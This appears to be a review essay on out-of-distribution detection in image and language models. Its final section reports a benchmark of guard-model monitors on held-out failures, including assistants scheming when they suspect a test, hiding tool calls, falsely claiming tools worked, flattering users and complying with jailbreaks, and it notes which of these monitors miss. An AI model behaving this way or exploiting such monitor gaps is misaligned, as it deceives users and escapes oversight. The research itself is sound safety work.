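A similar problem occurs with text. A language model trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, was 96.3% accurate on new pairs from the same source. At the same kind of threshold, a detector using the model's confidence scores also accepted more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, another collection, as in-distribution. SNLI uses the same task as MultiNLI, so many of the model's confident answers may have been right. Accepting these examples is a failure only if the detector is meant to recognize a new source.

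### Attempted repairs

Li and colleagues then examined several popular remedies. Combining confidence and distance helped on only some tests. Performance improved with model size, but very slowly. Even a large DINOv2 model pretrained on web-scale data had what they call an irreducible error of more than 5% on the hardest test.

*Outlier exposure* adds unrelated pictures to the training set and trains the network to give every label the same probability on them. This improved detection of most new classes. But it also made the network less confident on anything unusual, and its accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes fell by more than 10%. A hospital that trains its classifier to flag strange scans could therefore make it less accurate on scans from a new scanner.

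Another remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like the known classes.

Another approach compares many models that all fit the training data and flags inputs on which they disagree. Li and colleagues object that, with unlimited training data, only one model would remain plausible, so the disagreement would disappear even though strange inputs would still exist. They tested this by retraining only the last layer of a network, and detection got worse as the training set grew.

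But this objection assumes that enough data would leave only one model that fits. In the running example, two rules that disagree about indoor dogs would still fit even with unlimited pictures. The objection is stronger against methods that consider only a narrow set of models, as this experiment did.

Their argument against density estimation uses a simple case with single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model centred on 0 is exactly right, and its AUROC is about 86%. If someone moves the model's centre far to the left, it describes the familiar inputs terribly, but its AUROC rises to about 92%, because density now falls steadily from left to right. (If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the same bad model would score about 8%, so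 this isn't a recipe for better detectors.)

The right way to rank inputs in this example is by the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar), but a density model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues found the same conflict with ImageNet features. As they simplified a density model's description of how the features vary, it fit familiar pictures less well but became steadily better at detecting new ones.

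### Are flawed detectors still useful?

The best reply to this critique is that users need to know which answers to distrust, and rarely need to know whether an input came from a different distribution. Low confidence is evidence that an answer may be wrong, even if it doesn't establish where the input came from. Computing the ratio that Li and colleagues would prefer also requires the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has, so every detector has to assume something about what will go wrong.

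Detectors are also easy to add. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, point out that many can be added to a trained model without changing its ordinary accuracy, and that raising a warning can be easier than giving a correct answer. A detector that catches only some mistakes can still be useful if a person checks the inputs it flags.

The reply works for a system that can tolerate missed cases. It is much weaker for one that depends on the detector to catch every unknown object, because many new-class pictures went undetected in Li and colleagues' tests.

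### New styles look stranger than new classes

Test sets for new-class detection often differ from the training data in style as well as class. If the known classes come from ImageNet and the new ones from a collection of nature photographs, a detector can score well by responding only to the difference in style.

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to remove this shortcut. It contains 31,807 pictures from 637 classes. These classes come from the same larger collection as ImageNet's standard 1,000 but aren't among them. The researchers removed classes that contain a known class, as "frozen dessert" contains "ice cream", or belong to one. They also spent 20 hours removing classes that people can't reliably tell from known ones, such as violas, which look like violins.

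They tested nine detectors on 13 networks trained on ImageNet. In the middle column of the table below, the inputs that a new-class detector should pass are sketches of the known classes. The last column covers *failure detection*, in which the detector should pass photographs that the network labels correctly and flag everything else.

| Detector | Known photographs against new classes | Known sketches against new classes | Failure detection |
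|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 39.9% | 83.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 30.7% | 65.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 26.3% | 55.0% |

Every detector scored below 50% on the sketches. The nearest-neighbour detector gave a sketch of a known class a lower score than a photograph of an unknown class in about 74% of comparisons. This suggests that a detector may flag the pencil cat more readily than a photograph of a bicycle, although only the cat belongs to a known class.

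None of the newer detectors beat MSP by as much as one point at detecting new classes in ordinary photographs, although several had beaten it by three to six points on an older test set. Max-logit detected new classes slightly better than MSP, but Yang and colleagues found that it did so by giving higher ranks to mislabelled photographs of known classes, not by giving lower ranks to new classes. This makes max-logit worse at catching the network's mistakes.

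One example used a zoomed-in version of an ostrich picture that a network had recognized with nearly 100% confidence. The network was still 98% confident on the zoomed version, and MSP ranked it above 95.3% of the new-class pictures. ViM, which combines features and logits, ranked the original above 99% of the new-class pictures but the zoomed version above only 61.6%.

They also ran detectors on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing and so had no familiar inputs. The detectors should have performed at chance, and on new classes they did. But they tended to flag blurred photographs and accept noisy ones, so part of their response to style comes from the network's structure and the scoring method rather than from training.

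A low score for a sketch can be appropriate, because networks of this kind mislabel many sketches. In failure detection on sketches, MSP had an AUROC of 76.8%. These are older networks trained only on ImageNet, so the results may not apply to models trained on web data, which have probably seen sketches.

### No detector works best on every shift

Guille-Escuret and colleagues compared detectors on five kinds of shift in a benchmark called BROAD. It includes new classes, adversarial changes, synthetic images from generative models, and corruptions such as blur and snow. The fifth kind consists of photographs in which objects from at least two known classes take up much of the picture, such as a dog beside a cat. These are some of the AUROC scores for a vision transformer, a common type of image network:

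| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Two known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91% | 58% | 65% | 79% | 72% |
| Energy | 96% | 60% | 66% | 84% | 71% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97% | 75% | 69% | 83% | 63% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89% | 86% | 72% | 96% | 26% |
| Combined scores | 95% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 73% |

The Mahalanobis score averaged over all layers was the best single score on adversarial changes and corruptions. On pictures with two known classes, it did far worse than guessing, rating most of them as more typical than ordinary ImageNet photographs. The combined detector learns which combinations of values several scores usually take, and flags unusual combinations even if each score looks normal on its own. It was rarely the best on any shift but had the highest average, 84%, compared with 78% for the best single detector.

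(These results are from 2023 and an older generation of models. Generated images in particular have changed a great deal since then.)

Pictures with two known classes are the closest BROAD comes to novel combinations. Unlike a picture of a dog on a carpet, a picture of a dog beside a cat has no single right label. Such pictures may also not be new to the network. Li and colleagues count photographs with several known classes as in-distribution because ImageNet already contains many of them.

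Detectors for text show why the best score depends on the shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides an input into semantic features s and background features b, which correspond to content and style. In a film review, "beautifully" would be semantic and "movie" would be background. If the two kinds of feature are independent, and the background is independent of the label,

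p(x) = p(s) · p(b), but p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) · p(y).

The background affects the density of the text but not the ideal classifier's confidence. A confidence score should therefore miss a change of background, while a density score has to distinguish a change in meaning from all the other ways texts vary.

The experiments mostly supported this. When the new texts came from unseen news categories, confidence detected them with an AUROC of 78.9%, compared with 60.2% for density. When a model trained on film reviews was given Yelp reviews of businesses, confidence scored 57.5% and density 98.7%. Density did better in 11 of the 12 tests in which the domain changed. These experiments used RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are small language models by current standards. One weakness of density is that repeating words makes a text more predictable and can raise its score.

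The Yelp reviews did not need flagging, because the classifier labelled 94.4% of them correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% it got on film reviews. In a test closer to Li and colleagues' SNLI example, a classifier trained on MultiNLI lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on SNLI, which supports the suspicion that many of the confident answers in their example were right.

### Unusual but answerable

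*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) compares how unusual an input looks with how well a model classifies it. The researchers trained 50 copies of a small image network to recognize ten kinds of object in simulated radar images with heavy noise added. They then applied a nearest-neighbour detector, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar images. The table gives the range over the four networks they examined most closely.

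| Test images | Flagged | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the training noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of everyday objects | 100% | no right answer |
| Random noise | 100% | no right answer |

The detector rated the clean simulated images as more unusual than the real ones, but the networks classified the clean ones more accurately. For one network, the detector flagged 92% of the clean images. The network classified 91.7% of those correctly, compared with 83.2% of the images that passed. The lack of noise in the clean images was a property absent from training, but it did little harm.

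Rainey and colleagues describe such inputs as *in-task* but not in-distribution, and conclude that the detector's score can't substitute for accuracy. But among the real images from similar angles, all four networks were 10 to 24 points less accurate on the ones the detector flagged. Across the 50 networks, those with fewer of these images flagged tended to be more accurate on them, but the correlation was weak (0.36) and was not statistically significant for any of the other three sets of radar images.

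The study tested only one detector on one type of network, and its steeper-angle set has only 114 images from two classes. Still, it shows that strangeness and the lack of a right answer are different properties. A developer who knew only that the detector had flagged over 90% of a batch couldn't tell whether the batch held clean images that the network handles well or steeper-angle ones that it often gets wrong.

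### Naming the kind of shift

A detector would be more useful if it reported what was strange about an input, since a user might clean up a blurred photograph but send a photograph of a new class to a person. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that a single score can't do this in general. Suppose the score is the distance from the centre of the familiar data. If a blurred picture lies five units north of the centre and a picture of a new class lies five units east, both get the same score. The paper proves more generally that for almost any single score, there are two different unfamiliar distributions that produce exactly the same scores as the familiar one, so the score can't tell the three apart.

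Its alternative, DISC, uses a diffusion model trained to remove noise from familiar pictures. DISC adds several levels of noise to a new picture, has the model remove the noise, and compares the picture before and after the removal. The comparisons include pixels, local structure, texture and the learned features of another network. A small network trained on labelled examples then uses the resulting list of numbers, instead of one score, to name the kind of shift.

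With ImageNet as the familiar data and five kinds of unfamiliar pictures, this network was right 62% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. No ordinary detector's score got above 23% on its own, and a network given all of those scores got 34%. But with the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures as the familiar data, DISC got 71.3% and the network given all the ordinary scores got 70.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, having several scores seems to matter more than using a diffusion model.

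The five "kinds" were mostly whole datasets, such as handwritten digits or butterflies, so the network may have learned to recognize datasets rather than kinds of shift. It also needed examples of every kind in advance. When the researchers grouped the lists without using labels, accuracy fell to 48% on ImageNet and 51% on CIFAR-10. DISC is also slower than ordinary detectors because it runs the diffusion model at many noise levels.

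### Novel combinations and new features

None of these studies tests whether a detector can tell a novel combination from a new feature. A detector built to do this could check each factor separately and then check them together. An indoor dog would pass the separate checks but fail the joint one, while a sketch would fail the separate check on its medium.

Such a detector would need a list of factors and a reliable way to identify each one in the picture. Schott and colleagues' networks often misidentified the factors in new combinations, which is when the detector would need to get them right. It would also be hard to train a network to identify the medium from a dataset of only photographs, because the dataset has no examples of other media.

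Even the broader distinction between new classes and new styles is still a research problem. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of models that adjust themselves while in use, describes handling both kinds of shift at once as a largely open direction. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) introduces a tool that estimates from samples how much a dataset's inputs have changed and how much the link between inputs and answers has changed, but it doesn't sort individual pictures.

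A method called Detectron comes closer to testing whether the training data determine the answer. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) explains that it checks how easily classifiers can disagree on a batch of new inputs. New classifiers must keep the original classifier's answers on familiar data while changing as many as possible on the batch. With a batch of indoor cats, changing the answers would conflict with the training pictures. With a batch of indoor dogs, a classifier could change every answer by switching between the two rules that fit all the training pictures. The test could also flag a batch of sketches, so a flag would show that the training data don't determine the answers, but not whether the cause was a new combination or a new feature.

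## How the classes apply to language models

The cat-or-dog classifier has one training set, but a language model is trained in several stages, each with its own distribution, so "absent from training" can mean absent from one stage or from all of them. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In *instruction tuning*, it learns to imitate good answers to requests. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own answers, and training makes those that receive a high reward more likely.

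The same prompt can belong to different classes at different training stages, so calling it "out of distribution" is informative only if the stage is named. Suppose a company instruction-tunes a model only on English requests. A request in Swahili is in-distribution for pretraining, because the web has plenty of Swahili, but its language is a new feature for instruction tuning. The model may understand the request but not apply a habit it learned from the English examples, such as keeping its answers short. Safety training also covers far fewer situations than pretraining, so a prompt can be in-distribution for pretraining but not for safety training.

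In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers are part of its training data, so the training distribution changes as the model does. In ordinary use, each token the model writes also becomes part of the input for the next one, so even with a familiar prompt, an early mistake can lead to a half-finished answer unlike anything in training.

### What could be unfamiliar?

New strings are too common for newness to be a useful test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a training set of a few trillion tokens contains almost none of them. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but sensible new ones are easy to write. If someone invents a word, defines it as a noisy, corrugated ball of pink glass, and asks what happens when the ball falls on the floor, a language model will answer that it probably breaks.

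New tokens are too rare to be much use either, since the vocabulary is fixed before training. (A few tokens may hardly ever occur in the training text, and their weights then stay close to their random starting values, like the weight on pencil strokes in the toy classifier.)

People online have also suggested that a text is out of distribution if it falls outside the region that the training texts occupy in the model's internal features. But this definition doesn't identify which texts those are, and it has the same problems as the convex hull and the other measures of distance. Others have given examples that seem strange to anyone, such as one word repeated 1,700 times followed by a question mark. These examples leave open whether ordinary language can ever be out of distribution.

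A third suggestion is to count an input as out-of-distribution if it is unusual and might lead to an unreasonable answer without anyone noticing. The example was a thought experiment in which the only way to stop a nuclear bomb is to say an offensive word, and GPT-3.5 advised letting the bomb go off. The person who proposed this definition attributed the answer to reinforcement learning from human ratings, not pretraining. That is a guess, but it fits the idea that a prompt can resemble the data used in one training stage but not another. The definition depends partly on the model's mistakes, so it can't be used to predict them.

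*Rule Extrapolation in Language Modeling* avoids the difficulty by using formal languages, which, unlike English, are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For example, one rule might require equal numbers of a's and b's, and another that every a come before every b. All the training strings follow both rules. A prompt that begins "ba" breaks the second rule, so it is certainly outside the training support, and researchers can check whether the model's continuation still follows the first.

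### Four requests

The four classes still apply to text if you specify both the features and the training stage. The table is for an assistant whose instruction tuning included many tasks and formats, all in English.

| Request | For pretraining | For instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Summarize this email** | in-distribution | in-distribution |
| **Summarize this email as a crossword clue** | unknown | novel combination |
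| **Summarize this email, written in Swahili** | in-distribution | new feature |
| **Apply rule zeb-4 to this email** | no basis for an answer | no basis for an answer |

The second row assumes that instruction tuning included summaries and crossword clues but never a summary in the form of a clue. It is hard to find out whether the web contains one. A regional dialect or an unusual file format could replace Swahili in the third row. A rare enough dialect would also be a new feature relative to the pretraining data.

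"Rule zeb-4" is a better candidate for truly new text than random characters. Like the unfamiliar letter codes in the earlier example, it has a meaning that never appeared in training. If the prompt explains that zeb-4 means "delete every second sentence", the request becomes familiar. An image classifier has to rely on what it learned in training, but a language model can also get the missing information from the prompt. The pink glass ball causes no trouble for the same reason.

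A question can look ordinary even when a language model has no basis for answering it. "Who won last night's match?" has familiar words in a familiar order, and the web has many similar questions with answers. But if the match took place after training ended, and the model can't look it up, nothing in its training determines the answer. A detector that only flags unusual wording would miss this question.

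### Checking without the training data

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a request was in it. Even when the data is available, a text search finds only exact or near-exact matches. To show that a combination is new, researchers have to describe every training example by its features, as they did when they counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M. Failing to find one dialect poem also proves little about whether the dialect is new, because the training data may contain other text in that dialect (domain contamination).

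A model's performance can serve as a substitute for knowledge of its training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) examines which sentence patterns models have learned to associate with which subjects. When the exact training distribution was unknown, the study treated high accuracy on a pattern as a sign that the model had seen it. This is practical but partly circular, because if accuracy is used to decide which inputs are familiar, it can't also show how well the model handles unfamiliar ones.

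Another option is to use the model's confidence or internal features, but this has all the weaknesses of the detectors for images. The forum post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* looks for a method that needs only the model's weights. It reviews six existing methods and concludes that each one either requires a set of in-distribution examples or depends on classifiers being less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

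Outsiders can also write the test after the model's training has ended, or invent operations like zeb-4. The most reliable method is to add a training stage to an existing model and deliberately leave something out of that stage. The researchers then know what the new stage lacked, although they still don't know what pretraining contained.

### Skills learned separately

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) uses this method with skills that are easy to check. In one set of tests, each skill changes a string of digits. "Shift left" turns 26647378 into 66473782, and "swap pairs" turns that into 66747328. For each skill, the researchers trained a *soft prompt*, a block of 20 learned vectors placed before the input as if they were words, and left the language model's weights unchanged. They trained each skill alongside operations the model already knew, but never alongside another new skill.

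The test put two new skills in front of the same input, so the model had to apply both in one step. On digits, the four models tested had average accuracies between 0.9% and 6.4%. When they instead applied the skills in two steps, with the first skill's output as the second's input, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. Three models that learned to edit short records reached at most 7.6% in one step and at least 99% in two.

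The two-step version turns a novel combination into two in-distribution inputs. Language models that write out intermediate results can often do this themselves. The comparison with the one-step version isn't perfectly even, because two steps also give the model more computation.

A follow-up on two of the digit models shows that a learned combination can be narrow. The researchers retrained each skill next to other learned skills, and median accuracy on those combinations rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. They then replaced the other skills with new blocks that performed the same operations and scored at least 90% alone. Accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, and it was zero with operations held out of the retraining. A person would consider "shift left" the same feature whichever block performs it, but it was not the same feature for these models.

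The models were small (at most 7 billion parameters), and people don't normally give instructions as soft prompts. When written procedures and examples replaced the blocks, the largest record-editing model did much better, coming within ten points of its two-step accuracy on 16 of the 18 pairs of edits to different parts of a record. The failure was therefore partly due to how the skills were stored, and the 7.6% result shouldn't be expected to carry over to a chatbot asked in English to do two things.

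### Does practice on single skills transfer?

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary written tasks in which a model had to carry out operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list or deleting one. One copy of each model trained on single operations, and another trained on sequences of them for the same number of steps. The main model, Qwen3-4B, trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and was tested on problems of length up to 30.

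Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but did little for sequences, especially those that mixed insertions with deletions. Training on sequences improved both. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same asymmetry on mixed sequences. In the hardest task, which required the model to combine results from several branches, all versions were nearly perfect on single steps. On the whole task, the score of the version trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero as the problems got longer. The version trained on whole tasks did much better, but its score also declined sharply.

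He and colleagues give two reasons. First, errors compound. A model that gets each operation right 98% of the time, independently, will complete 30 in a row only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). Second, the later steps start from lists the model has produced itself, which single-operation practice may not cover. Another, simpler reason may be that the rules "carry out one operation and stop" and "carry out every operation in the request" give the same answers on all the single-operation examples, so only pretraining can favour the second rule.

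Mathematics problems gave a similar result in Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*. They trained Qwen models with reinforcement learning on problems from known templates and tested three kinds of change, which are close to the classes used here:

- *Exploratory* problems are more complex versions of a familiar type, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on an octagon. Complexity takes a new value.
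- *Compositional* problems need two skills the model practised separately. After finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, it has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- *Transformative* problems look familiar but need a different strategy, such as counting all the possibilities and subtracting the invalid ones instead of listing cases.

Training clearly helped with the first kind, gave only limited gains on the second, and made little or no difference on the third. The transformative problems need a strategy that is standard in school competitions, so it was very likely included in pretraining and missing only from the later training. Calling these problems truly out of distribution would therefore be too strong.

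In other experiments, models learned to combine skills when their training included some combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of problems joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three, which were not in its training, compared with 40.3% for a copy trained on the original, separate problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

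*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved games with more numbers than those in training and wrote expressions with structures absent from training. But they remained unreliable on some structures, even when these had no more levels of calculation than others they could handle.

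*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. The two studies used different tasks, and pretraining may have prepared the models better for one of them. As with SCAN and CFQ, a model trained from scratch could give yet another result.

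### Familiar facts in another subject's sentences

Shaib and colleagues held out combinations of content and style. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own *syntactic template*, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For example, facts about countries used sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They then tested the models on the same facts in a template from another kind of fact. The fact and the template had both appeared in the fine-tuning data, but never together.

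| Model size | Own template | Own template, with antonyms | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Swapping the template cut accuracy by about half, and larger models did no better. The middle column gives results for prompts in which key words were replaced with their opposites, which made the original answer wrong. The models nearly always gave that answer anyway, so they were relying heavily on the sentence pattern.

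However, the design makes the drop hard to interpret. Each kind of fact occurred with only one template, so the model could not learn from the fine-tuning data which of the two mattered, just as the coin was always at the right-hand end in CoinRun's training levels. Shaib and colleagues also made the sentences deliberately vague to avoid giving away the subject. "Paris has a fundamental association with" could end with "France" or "Europe", and the template may have been the only sign of which answer was expected. A model that used the template to choose between them was partly doing what the data required, and part of the drop may come from questions that had become ambiguous.

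The effects were weaker and less consistent in models the researchers had not fine-tuned themselves. On a set of sentence pairs, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 61% to 46% when reworded templates came from another subject, while Llama 4 Maverick's fell only from 84% to 81%.

### Failures missing from a monitor's training

Companies often run a second model, called a guard model, that reads conversations and labels them safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines how well guard models recognize kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from their training. Testing this on existing guard models would have required discovering several entirely new kinds of failure, because those models have trained on vast safety datasets. Developers would then probably have added the new failures to the next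 generation's training data, and the test would soon have been out of date.

They avoided this by training their own guard models on a restricted dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), provides 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and 533,620 general instruction-following examples. Both sets leave out certain known failures, which appear in seven test sets instead. They checked for leaks by having another language model search samples of the training data for the property that defines each test set. The model usually flagged less than 1% of the samples, and most of those were flagged by mistake.

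Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the test sets are still not new relative to the pretraining data. They argue that guard models learn which behaviour counts as harmful in later training stages, so leaving examples out of those stages simulates truly new inputs.

They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. They also tested guard models combined with two detectors. One measures *perplexity*, which is high when a language model predicts the tokens of a conversation badly. The other is the Mahalanobis detector, fitted to safe training conversations. The combined score is

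S = S_guard + λ · S_OOD,

where λ is the largest weight that does not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. Choosing λ this way requires no examples of the held-out failures. The table shows the share of each test set that the monitors caught, using Gemma 2 9B as the underlying model.

| Test set | What the assistant does | Guard model | Guard model and both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
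| **Jailbreaks** | complies with a disguised harmful request | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| **Missing tools** | claims that a failed or nonexistent tool worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| **Hidden tool calls** | conceals that it used a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| **Insecure code** | writes code with security flaws | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| **Scheming** | notices a possible test and plans harm | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| **Extreme sycophancy** | flatters the user instead of being truthful | 49.9% | 59.9% |
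| **Controlling** | tries to direct the user's actions | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| **Average** | | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on, but an average of only 31.3% on the held-out kinds. Adding the Mahalanobis detector alone raised that average to 38.1%. Feng and colleagues publish higher averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors, because they also count the familiar kinds. No method they tried reached 20% on either tool set or on insecure code. With a stricter threshold that flagged only 0.5% of ordinary safe conversations, adding both detectors raised the published average by only about two points.

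The missing-tools set resembles the indoor dog example. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded, and every conversation with tool calls had the label "safe". A guard model could therefore learn that all such conversations are safe. This rule fits every training example but fails when the assistant lies about an error. Perplexity doesn't help much here, because only a few tokens are unusual and averaging over the whole conversation hides them.

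More varied training data helped with some failures. Feng and colleagues trained one monitor on six of the seven test sets and compared it with six monitors, each trained on one of those sets. They counted a conversation as caught by the six if any of them flagged it. With the scheming set held out, the single monitor caught 82% of the scheming conversations, compared with 58% for the six together. On jailbreaks it caught fewer, 61% compared with 69%.

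MOOD also tests a harmless new feature, using 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them, though a monitor that never flags anything would have done equally well. Adding the Mahalanobis detector raised the share flagged to 98.4%. When Feng and colleagues included 20 Swahili conversations in the detector's training data, the rate fell to 7.6%, with little change in the share of unsafe conversations caught. A developer can therefore remove most of these false alarms with a few added examples, but only after someone has noticed the problem and confirmed that the conversations are harmless.
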